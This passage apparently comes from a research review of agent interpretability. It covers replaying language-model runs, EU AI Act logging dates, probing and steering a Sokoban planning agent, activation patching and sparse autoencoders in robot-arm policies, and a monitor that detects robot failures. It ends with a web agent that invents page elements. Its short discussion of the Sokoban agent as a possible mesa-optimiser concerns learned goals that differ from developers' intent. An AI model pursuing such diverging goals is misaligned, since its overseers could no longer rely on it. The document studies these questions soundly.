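The probabilities take the most space to store, but they help reproduce the original words after a change to an earlier step. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens according to their probabilities, then picks the token whose part of the range contains a random number. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the original run, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the change. The second word's part of the range moves from 0.5–0.8 to 0.4–0.7, although its probability is the same. Reusing the random number therefore gives the same word only 80% of the time. A method called maximal coupling keeps the original word as often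 as the new probabilities allow, which is 90% of the time here, but it needs both sets of probabilities.

The gap can be much larger with realistic vocabularies. Mahale compared pairs of artificial distributions in which 18% of the probability had moved. Maximal coupling gave the same token 82% of the time in every case. Reusing the random number gave the same token 63% of the time in the best case, which had a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and 0.4% of the time in the worst, which had 100,000. Mahale has not tried this on a language model. Even at 82% per token, ten consecutive tokens would match only about 14% of the time, so two versions of a run would soon be worded differently.

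Replaying a run may not reproduce the original, even when nothing has changed. Mahale cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random choice. The model produced 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that prevents this, all 1,000 answers were the same. Shah also got exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Where neither solution is possible, Mahale proposes first replaying the run unchanged to see how much it varies, then ignoring any effect smaller than that variation.

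### What the EU AI Act requires

These logs could matter legally because the EU's AI Act gives people a right to have some automated decisions explained. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. Mahale accepts that it doesn't have to explain which step inside the system was responsible.

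Mahale argues that the right has applied since 2 August 2026, while the duty to keep logs for such systems starts only on 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms both dates. The first is the Act's general starting date, and the second is later because the regulation postpones the part of the Act that contains the logging duty. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the duty starts on 2 August 2028.

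However, the regulation also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of the right before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that launches an agent early might therefore never have to keep these logs under the Act.

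The logging duty is loose. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. The article sets minimum contents, such as the times of use and the input that produced a match, only for remote biometric identification. Mahale concludes that a lender could comply and still be unable to say which retrieval or tool call decided an application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the article demands more, and that the usual records of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of it where people and AI work together. A European standard on logging may settle the matter. The draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, but Mahale could not consult it because it is not a public document.

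## A Sokoban agent: reading a plan that lasts the whole puzzle

Attribution methods work backwards from an outcome to the steps that led to it. Knowing early in a run what the agent will do would often be more useful. This should be possible if the agent stores a plan in its memory and researchers can read it. The clearest case so far is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

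Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Sokoban with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner stays there for good, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one move to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates all three layers three times before each move. The agent learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, and it solves 97.3% of puzzles it has not seen before. Researchers call it model-free because it has no built-in model of the game, such as the internal board a chess program uses to try out moves before choosing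 one.

### What counts as planning

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually require an explicit model, which would rule this agent out from the start. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence which actions it takes.

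The second condition is the most demanding. A robot arm that replays a memorised movement might hold its future moves in its activations and then carry them out, but it would not be planning in this sense. The definition doesn't require a plan to last, so an agent that worked out a new plan before every move and then forgot it would still qualify.

### Labels that change while the plan stays the same

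What happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on the squares next to it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square. They defined two concepts for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the run.

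Suppose a box stands on the first of five squares in a clear row, the target is on the fifth, and the agent pushes the box all the way to the right. The labels for the second concept are then:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first push | right | right | right | right | never |
| After one push | never | right | right | right | never |
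| After two pushes | never | never | right | right | never |

The labels change after every push, although the agent follows the same plan throughout. In the key-and-door example, a reader could mistake a similar change for a change of plan. Here each row gives the whole remaining route, so a reader can see that the rows differ only by the move the agent has just made.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these labels from the agent's memory. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. A larger one also uses the numbers for the eight squares around it. The baseline probes cover the same squares but use the board instead of the agent's memory.

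Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines how many of the squares with a given label the probe finds and how often it is right when it predicts that label. Averaged equally over the five labels, with 1 as a perfect score, the results are:

| Prediction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
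|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next entry, from one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Next box push, from one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Agent's next entry, from nine squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push, from nine squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is very easy to beat, because its only input is whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The nine-square baseline is a fairer comparison, and probes on the agent's memory still score far higher. But that baseline is limited too, because a linear probe given nine squares can't compute a route across the rest of the board. The scores show that the memory contains information about distant future moves, but not that the agent uses it.

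Bush and colleagues also used probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead from a whole layer of its memory. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the small ones but did only slightly better than their baseline. The agent seems to store its plan by place rather than by time. Researchers who had tried only these larger probes might have concluded that it had no plan.

### Extra time to think

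If the agent is still working on its plan when it first moves, extra time beforehand should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra updates per puzzle. Over those updates, the labels decoded from its memory predicted what it later did with steadily increasing accuracy.

They also built puzzles with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target, the obvious first move, blocks the corridor. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the puzzles when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In examples with the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the agent's planned first push changed.

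This is good evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. Most of the other evidence consists of individual examples in puzzles that Bush and colleagues designed. In some, the decoded plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one. In others, the researchers added a wall across the planned route during the game, and the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some puzzles but not in others.

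### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed it. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each label, w_k, and it scores the label by multiplying these weights with the 32 numbers stored for the square, g, and adding up the results. To make the memory represent label k at that square, they added the weights to the stored numbers:

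g′ = g + w_k

The researchers designed puzzles that can be solved by a short route or a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In Agent-Shortcut puzzles the agent can walk along either route, and in Box-Shortcut puzzles it can push one box along either route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. A trial succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of similar size.

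| Puzzles and weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often. Their success rates in the Agent-Shortcut puzzles varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across only five sets of weights. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes make the agent avoid it. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random weights hardly ever worked there, and the result for boxes in layer 1 is the weakest.

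Sending an agent the long way round makes it play worse, but so could many kinds of damage. Bush and colleagues therefore also steered the agent in 200 corridor puzzles that it could not solve without extra time. Adding the right direction at the corridor entrance, or at the box beside it, let the agent solve puzzles it otherwise failed, though how well this worked depended on the layer.

In the shortcut puzzles, the researchers reapplied the "never" weights at every step. The experiment therefore shows that the agent follows the plan in its memory, but not that a changed plan lasts for the rest of the puzzle.

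### How the network extends and prunes a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the plan arises. They studied a different DRC agent with the same three layers and three updates. We can view the 32 numbers per square in each layer as 32 maps of the board, called channels, which makes 96 in all. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves. If a channel for "push right" is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

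The network builds a path roughly as follows:

1. It activates path channels near the boxes and targets. In the row of five squares, "push right" would become active at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, from which a push reaches the target.
2. It extends these pieces. Small grids of weights called kernels pass the activation on to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box to square 2 and backwards from the target to square 3, until the pieces meet. Weaker kernels let a path turn, so it tends to go straight until something blocks it.
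3. It prunes paths that don't work. Walls produce negative activation, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route develop.
4. It chooses between routes. Where two directions compete at one square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

After the agent makes a planned move, the next observation shows the agent and the box in new positions. This new observation cancels the activation for the completed move and leaves the rest of the path in place, which explains the pattern of labels in the row of five squares.

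When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel. The earlier push blocks the later one from the short-term channel until the agent has made the earlier push. The later push then moves into the short-term channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step by finding moments when part of a path faded next to a square with negative activation, then making that activation positive. This stopped the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative activation has other uses in those channels, such as choosing between routes.

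They also compared path channels with probes as ways to change the agent's next move in ordinary puzzles. For box movements, changing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and using a probe worked 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes also pick up channels that go along with the plan without driving it. The 20.7% for agent probes is far below the success rate of over 90% that Bush and colleagues reported, but the tests were very different. In many ordinary moves, the agent is pushing a box, and the channels for its own path then have little influence.

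### A preference that ordinary games would hide

The agent usually takes the shortest route, but an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that a preference for short routes isn't the reason. At the start of a puzzle, they put two unfinished paths into the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both, and the agent took the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one was still missing two, the agent took the shorter one.

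The network therefore seems to favour the path it can complete first. In ordinary games this is nearly always the shortest, because paths grow by about one square at a time. Watching the agent play, or decoding its plan at every step, would probably not have distinguished this from favouring the shortest path. The researchers set the paths only once, so the experiment also shows that a plan can persist on its own.

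Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal may differ from the one the developers intended. The evidence that this agent searches is strong, but the evidence that it has a goal is weaker, because Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate value for a whole plan. They argue that the path activations partly serve as one, since positive activation spreads from targets and negative activation from walls. But one could also describe the network as connecting boxes to targets by a fixed procedure, with no further aim.

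The account is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. The study covers only DRC agents playing Sokoban, though four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels.

### What other agents lack

We can learn so much from a single step partly because the agent depends on a plan that it carries in memory from move to move. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from one observation. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%.

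But a readable plan doesn't require memory. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with no memory, whose network processes each position through 24 blocks of layers. In preliminary tests, probes found the same two concepts. They predicted box pushes best at about the tenth block and the agent's movements best at about the sixteenth, as if the network settled the boxes' routes before the agent's. Steering worked very well at the first block. This agent must work out its plan again before every move. It can probably reach much the same plan each time because the whole board is visible and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. On a website or a busy road, an agent can't see everything, and things change without its doing anything.

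The fixed grid also helps, because each position in the DRC agent's memory corresponds to a square on the board, so researchers know where to look for a given part of the plan. Bush and colleagues expect this to hold for some other networks that process images, but not for many agents that control simulated robots. They also report preliminary signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but that game has a grid as well. Even in Sokoban, on boards much larger than those used in training, the activation fades after 10 to 15 squares and the plan breaks down. Taufeeque and colleagues partly fixed this by strengthening the weights that maintain the memory, which is further evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

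Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tried a harder setting. Their agent searches for food and water and avoids predators in a world of 96 by 96 squares, but sees only a 9 by 11 area at a time. A linear decoder reading the agent's memory could predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. However, the researchers had also trained the agent to report its own position. When they left out that part of the training, the decoder did no better than chance.

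They describe the result as evidence of planning, but it is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban result. The agent often returns to its starting point, so a decoder that knows where the agent is now could predict some of its later movement without any plan. They also did not test whether changing the decoded position would make the agent go somewhere else. Still, the result suggests that developers can make an agent easier to read by training it to represent something useful, which also improved its performance here.

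A plan can specify a destination without specifying a route. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a simulated ant that has to visit coloured areas. Switching on a single internal code for "go to blue" steered the ant to the blue area from different situations. Such a code leaves the movements open, so it can stay the same while the explanation of each movement changes. Plans may last a much shorter time in language-model agents. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), the measured effect of exchanging one plan for another fell to about a quarter of its initial size between the first action and the second.

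Being able to read what an agent knows about its current situation also doesn't show that it plans. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that do have an explicit model for predicting the results of their actions. When they added errors to such a model's predictions in a controlled test, the agent performed worse, but probes could still read the current state perfectly. Some trained agents also performed well even though their models predicted badly. The Sokoban probes avoid part of this problem because they predict future moves, and the steering experiments check that those predictions matter.

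Finally, someone had to guess the right concepts to probe. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. The best system, Station, recovered 75.8% of those 11 findings on average, but missed that the agent plans both forwards and backwards. Other systems recovered only 6% to 19%. Judging by their records, they seem to have chosen unsuitable concepts early on, which spoiled their later experiments.

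Taufeeque and colleagues didn't need a probe because they could inspect all 96 channels by hand and knew from the earlier studies to look for future moves. A large language model has far too many activations to inspect this way, and nobody can list in advance all the plans it might form.

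## Robot arms: features that change as the movement proceeds

A robot arm fetching a cup has to reach for it, close its gripper, lift the cup and carry it, so much of what its network computes must change during the movement. A Sokoban agent, by contrast, can keep the same plan in memory for a whole puzzle.

Many recent robot arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and returns movements. Developers usually take a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of people steering a robot. Researchers often study π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It has a vision-language part and a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the movements. The expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into the next 50 actions. Each action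 is seven numbers that set how the hand moves and turns and what the gripper does.

### The object, or the place where it used to be

VLAs succeed in over 90% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, but often fail if someone moves an object by a few centimetres. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether a VLA moves toward the object wherever it is or repeats a movement learned for the object's position in training. Ordinary runs can't distinguish the two, because the object is usually in that position. Steering a single feature doesn't help much either, since a feature that is active when the arm reaches for the soup could represent the soup or its usual position.

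They therefore extended activation patching to a whole episode:

1. They recorded a successful episode, A, and saved the activations of the action expert's last two layers at every time step.
2. They started an episode, B, with a different task.
3. At each time step of B, they overwrote the activations in those layers with the ones saved at the same step of A.
4. They let the arm carry out the resulting actions and looked at where it went.

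Patching a single step would not be enough to distinguish the two answers. It moves the hand only slightly, which is consistent with both, and at the next step the policy would receive a new image and might correct the movement. The difference becomes clear only when the hand reaches either an object or the place where one used to be.

To score an episode, Grant and colleagues compared each action with the actions in A and with those in an ordinary run of B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The score for step t is

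Δ_t = similarity to A − similarity to B

If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.30, Δ_t is 0.50 and the recorded episode has overridden the new one. If they are 0.62 and 0.60, Δ_t is only 0.02. The main results leave out such near-ties, which are steps where Δ_t lies between −0.05 and 0.05. For some models this makes a large difference:

| Model | Override rate, near-ties left out | Override rate, near-ties included | Share of near-ties |
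|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 20.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | – | – |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The only figure for GR00T that includes near-ties is 6.7%, but it comes from comparing the direction the hand moved, on fewer episodes. Only 5.6% of the steps compared were near-ties, so most of the drop from 57.0% must come from the different measure or the different episodes.

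The SmolVLA figure isn't directly comparable with the one for π0.5 either. It averages two experiments, one on the action expert (78.6%) and one on the vision-language part (25.6%). In SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues also replaced only part of each layer's output. They attribute the lower rate to the way SmolVLA connects its two parts, but the weaker intervention could explain some of it.

### What the override shows

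To test whether any strong disturbance would push the policy into some familiar movement, Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size as the recorded ones into π0.5. In 200 episodes, the arm's actions were closer to A's 45.5% of the time, about what chance would give, so the content of the recorded activations matters.

The order of the injected time steps matters less. When the researchers shuffled A's steps before injecting them, they counted an override in 87% of 54 episodes, compared with all 54 in the original order. An arm that goes through the steps in a random order can't be carrying out the original movement, so this way of counting overrides is lenient. On a stricter measure, the hand's whole path was closer to A's in 90.7% of episodes on one group of LIBERO tasks, 86.4% on another and 45.8% on long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower figure on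 long tasks to differences in episode length.

The π0.5 result has a more basic problem. The action expert has 18 layers, and overwriting the last two stops the camera image from influencing the action. Grant and colleagues report in an appendix that π0.5 then reproduces the recorded action exactly, provided it also starts from the recorded random numbers. Even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would repeat the old movement with those layers overwritten. The experiment confirms that the last layers hold a specific movement, as one would expect so close to the output, but it doesn't show how the policy chose that movement. Training π0.5 on a tenth of the data left the override rate at 54 out of 54 episodes, as one would also expect if the overwriting alone determines the movement.

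The same applies to their test on a physical arm, a UR10e running π0.5. They moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording, then injected the recorded activations. In 50 out of 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. Without the injection, the same policy reached the object in its new position, so this policy, at least, normally seems to pursue the object.

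Better evidence for replay comes from ordinary runs in simulation. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found that naming a different object in the instruction did not significantly change where the arm ended up. These results fit a policy that goes to remembered places, but a policy that simply performs badly in unfamiliar scenes might fail just as often. Recording where the hand closes in the failed runs would help distinguish the two.

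An edit made early in the network is more informative, because the later layers can still use the camera image. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports such an experiment. The instruction was to put one object in a basket, while a fixed edit to the activations at the object's name pointed to a second object. The positions of the objects and basket changed randomly in every trial. With the best kind of feature, the robot went for the second object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. It could not have done this by replaying one movement, so the edit must have specified the object and left the policy to find it.

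Grant and colleagues found that an early edit can also select a task in π0.5. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added one direction to the activations in the vision-language part. The arm completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 without the edit and 6 with a random direction. But they calculated the direction from runs in the same scenes, so this result doesn't show whether π0.5 could have found the objects elsewhere.

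### Steadier features, worse behaviour

If features flicker from one moment to the next, an explanation built on them will be hard to follow. One remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to give similar features at adjacent moments. Grant and colleagues tried a published version of this idea, which adds a second term to the training objective:

loss = reconstruction error + α × contrast term

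The contrast term is small when the features at one moment are more similar to those at the next moment than to those at other moments. The researchers set its weight, α, to 1.

On π0.5, the average similarity between the features of adjacent moments rose from 0.86 to 0.997, which means the angle between them shrank from about 31 degrees to about 4. The SAE's reconstructions still accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the activations. The change looks like an improvement by both measures.

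Grant and colleagues then ran the policies with each SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, so any information the SAE lost was also unavailable to the policy. The table shows the policies' success rates, averaged over layers and tasks. The pooled SAE, in the last column, works differently and is discussed below.

| Model | No SAE | Ordinary SAE | SAE trained for steadiness | Pooled SAE |
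|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 71.5% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 46.2% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 82.6% |

The steadier features did worse than ordinary ones on all five models. For π0.5, the difference was largest on long tasks, where success fell from 70.3% to 46.7%.

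Grant and colleagues attribute this to information that the training removed. Adjacent moments already shared most of their active features, so the easiest way to make them more alike was to even out how strongly each feature was active. Those small differences in strength had marked the phase of the movement, such as whether the hand was still approaching the object or already holding it. Without them, the policy has less information about when to close the gripper or start lifting.

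This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by trying to read the phase from the steadier features. On most of the models, the reconstruction became somewhat less accurate, which could account for part of the damage. The exception is GR00T, whose reconstruction improved slightly while its success still fell, though only by four points. They also tried just one value of α, and a smaller one might keep the phases while removing some of the flicker.

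The result still suggests that an explanation of a robot arm should track both abrupt events, such as a grasp, and the gradual changes between them, which the policy may also need.

### Averaging over the movement

Averaging causes a more extreme version of the same problem. The action expert in π0.5 has 50 positions, one for each of the next 50 actions. A pooled SAE averages the activations over these positions, finds features for the average and writes the same reconstruction back to all 50. If the first 20 actions lower the hand, the next 10 close the gripper and the last 20 lift, every position receives the same mixture of lowering, closing and lifting. π0.5's success rate was 81% with an ordinary SAE and 3% with a pooled one, although the pooled SAE reconstructed its averages almost perfectly.

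Pooled features can still be useful, but much depends on how one writes them back. Grant and colleagues also tried adding the SAE's change to the original activations instead of replacing them, which should preserve the differences between positions. In single matched tests with pooled SAEs, this raised success from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. They did not try it on π0.5.

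These tests also cast doubt on their claim that some models tolerate pooling better than others. They state that all the pooled results in the main comparison used replacement. But GR00T and X-VLA succeeded over 80% of the time in that comparison, and only 2.0% and 3.3% of the time with replacement in the matched tests. If the main results for these two models came from the gentler method, that could explain the apparent difference between models.

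Other SAEs have done less damage. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced π0.5's activations with ordinary SAE reconstructions and kept success above 95% at every layer they tested. OpenVLA, an older model that selects each part of an action from 256 fixed values, was far more fragile. At one middle layer, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet the robot never succeeded. Small errors changed which values the model selected. The arm typically came almost to a stop, so the camera kept showing the same scene and the model kept outputting actions that held the arm still, a failure that an open-loop test would have missed.

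### Features that change at events

Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at key moments. They first picked out these moments from the path of the hand alone, choosing the fewest points that reproduce the path when joined by straight lines. They then grouped similar moments from different runs into events, such as grasping or releasing an object. A feature scored highly if its activity spiked, rose or fell around these events, and zero if its activity was constant.

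To see whether such features matter, they switched them off one at a time and let the robot carry on. They compared the results with switching off the features that were most active near events, the most active overall and a random selection. In simulation, average success rates were:

| Features switched off, one at a time | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 action expert, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.4% |
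| Those that change most at events | 48.8% | 15.2% |
| Those most active near events | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| Those most active overall | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Random | 68.7% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features that changed at events were clearly the most important. In π0.5's action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature ruined the run, and the most active features did slightly more damage than those that changed at events. Switching off single features in π0.5's vision-language part made almost no difference. So an explanation that lists only the changing features could describe one model well but leave out essential parts of another.

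Even in OpenVLA, the features may not be specific to particular events. Switching off features chosen for one task harmed a different task nearly as much, which suggests that many movements depend on them. Jin and colleagues also found that strengthening either of two features in π0.5 could make the arm lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher without failing the task. One of the two came from the random selection. Weakening a feature in the last layer made a physical arm stay farther from the chips it had been told to approach. The team limited the strength of these edits because stronger ones could have made the arm move dangerously.

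A feature can also appear to change because of how the method divides a movement among features. An SAE feature has only one number, its strength, so an SAE may need several features to cover a hand's positions along a curve. As the hand moves, one feature fades and the next takes over, so the explanation seems to switch even though the hand has moved only a little. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* tests features made of three numbers each, which can represent the whole curve as one feature with a changing value. In the basket experiment, the robot completed the task in 93.3% of trials with these features and 75.0% with SAE features. The paper tested edits to what the policy sees and to its target position only on the first set of predicted actions, without letting the robot continue. SAEs did about as well or better on those tests in new scenes.

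### Detecting a failure while it happens

A robot arm can break things, so an early warning would be useful even without a full explanation. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor from SAE features with names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They chose each name from a fixed list and counted it as reliable only if it also fitted runs not used to choose it. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the policy selected the closing action too early.

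For every named feature, the monitor records whether the feature is active now, how often it has been active over three recent periods of different lengths, and how often it has switched on and off. The monitor adds these up with learned weights and raises an alarm if the total stays high for several frames. Without the recent activity rates and the switching rate, it was noticeably worse at detecting failures on two groups of tasks.

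On π0.5 in simulation, the named features did as well as a monitor given all the activations:

| | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a failed run scores above a successful one | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures detected | 99% | 95% |
| False alarms in successful runs | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

The first row shows the standard measure for such monitors, where 0.5 means guessing. On a physical arm, it was 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither was clearly better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these results to the short recordings, since the operator stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong.

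The monitor was much worse at identifying what had failed. A language model turned the monitor's output into a short diagnosis, which gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule applied to the same output did about as well. The named features were apparently enough to detect that a run was going badly, but covered too few phases of the task to identify how it was failing.

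Ahmed and colleagues scored the alarms on runs that had already finished, so no alarm changed what a robot did. They tested the features themselves in a closed loop, but only in simulation. In OpenVLA, 12 of the 14 features named for a direction of movement sent the arm that way when forced. In π0.5, forcing such a feature sent the arm the opposite way. Forcing the feature for movement along one axis cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. A feature can therefore predict a movement reliably without producing that movement when forced.

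### Retraining against a false grasp

Some failures persist because the policy continues as if an earlier step had worked. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied arms that close the gripper on empty air, carry nothing to the destination and open it there. They call this state hallucination. Each action after the missed grasp looks sensible on its own, and only the history shows that it serves no purpose.

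They found SAE features that were more active in such runs than in successful runs or in other failures, often around the moment of the false grasp. They then retrained the policy to suppress five of these features and strengthen five linked to success. They tested OpenVLA and π0.5 on separate sets of simulated tasks, with these average results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a state hallucination | 55.0% | 33.5% |
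| Runs that succeeded without one | 27.5% | 52.2% |

These were closed-loop tests, and 50 runs on a physical arm showed similar improvements. Most of the gain remained when the researchers left out the part of the retraining that strengthens the success features. But they didn't try suppressing five unrelated features, or simply training further on successful runs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the retraining works than that these features represent a false belief about the grasp. The features might instead respond to the sight of a closed, empty gripper.

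A policy also needs to recover from missed grasps, which it can learn from training data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* identifies a feature in π0.5 that becomes active during these recoveries. The paper used the feature to find recoveries in the training recordings, then trained a new policy that learned nothing from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the data. The test involved closing the gripper by hand just before a grasp and timing how long the policy took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds according to the paper's table, or from 1.89 to 14.25 according to its text. A policy that instead ignored a random selection of the same size averaged 4.34 seconds. When nobody interfered, the policy trained without recoveries still completed all 20 of its trials in about the usual time, so an ordinary test would not have revealed its slower recovery.

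## A web agent that invents buttons: tracing one error through a changing context

Agents that use websites can try to click a button or type into a search box that the page doesn't have, much as a robot arm can carry on as if it were holding a cup that it has missed. In November 2026, Aghzal and colleagues published a detailed attempt to explain this error in one web agent. They could predict the error and often prevent it, but they could not say how the model came to make it.

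The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and worked on live websites. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three of its earlier steps and a list of the available actions. It had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list, and the instructions forbade any other action. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

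One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car chain. The agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't in the list. It could have clicked "Shop" at the top of the page to browse the cars. Invented elements most often had names such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". When the researchers translated the activations of the later layers into words, the same names appeared, sometimes with the Chinese word for "search" first. They conclude that the model had settled on a generic way of doing the task without matching it to the page.

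### Predicting the error before the agent writes anything

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether its next action would be on the list. They scored the probes by AUC, as with the robot-arm monitor. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80 on episodes not used in training. This means it gave a randomly chosen invented action a higher score than a randomly chosen valid one about 80% of the time. Probes did much better once the model had begun to write its action.

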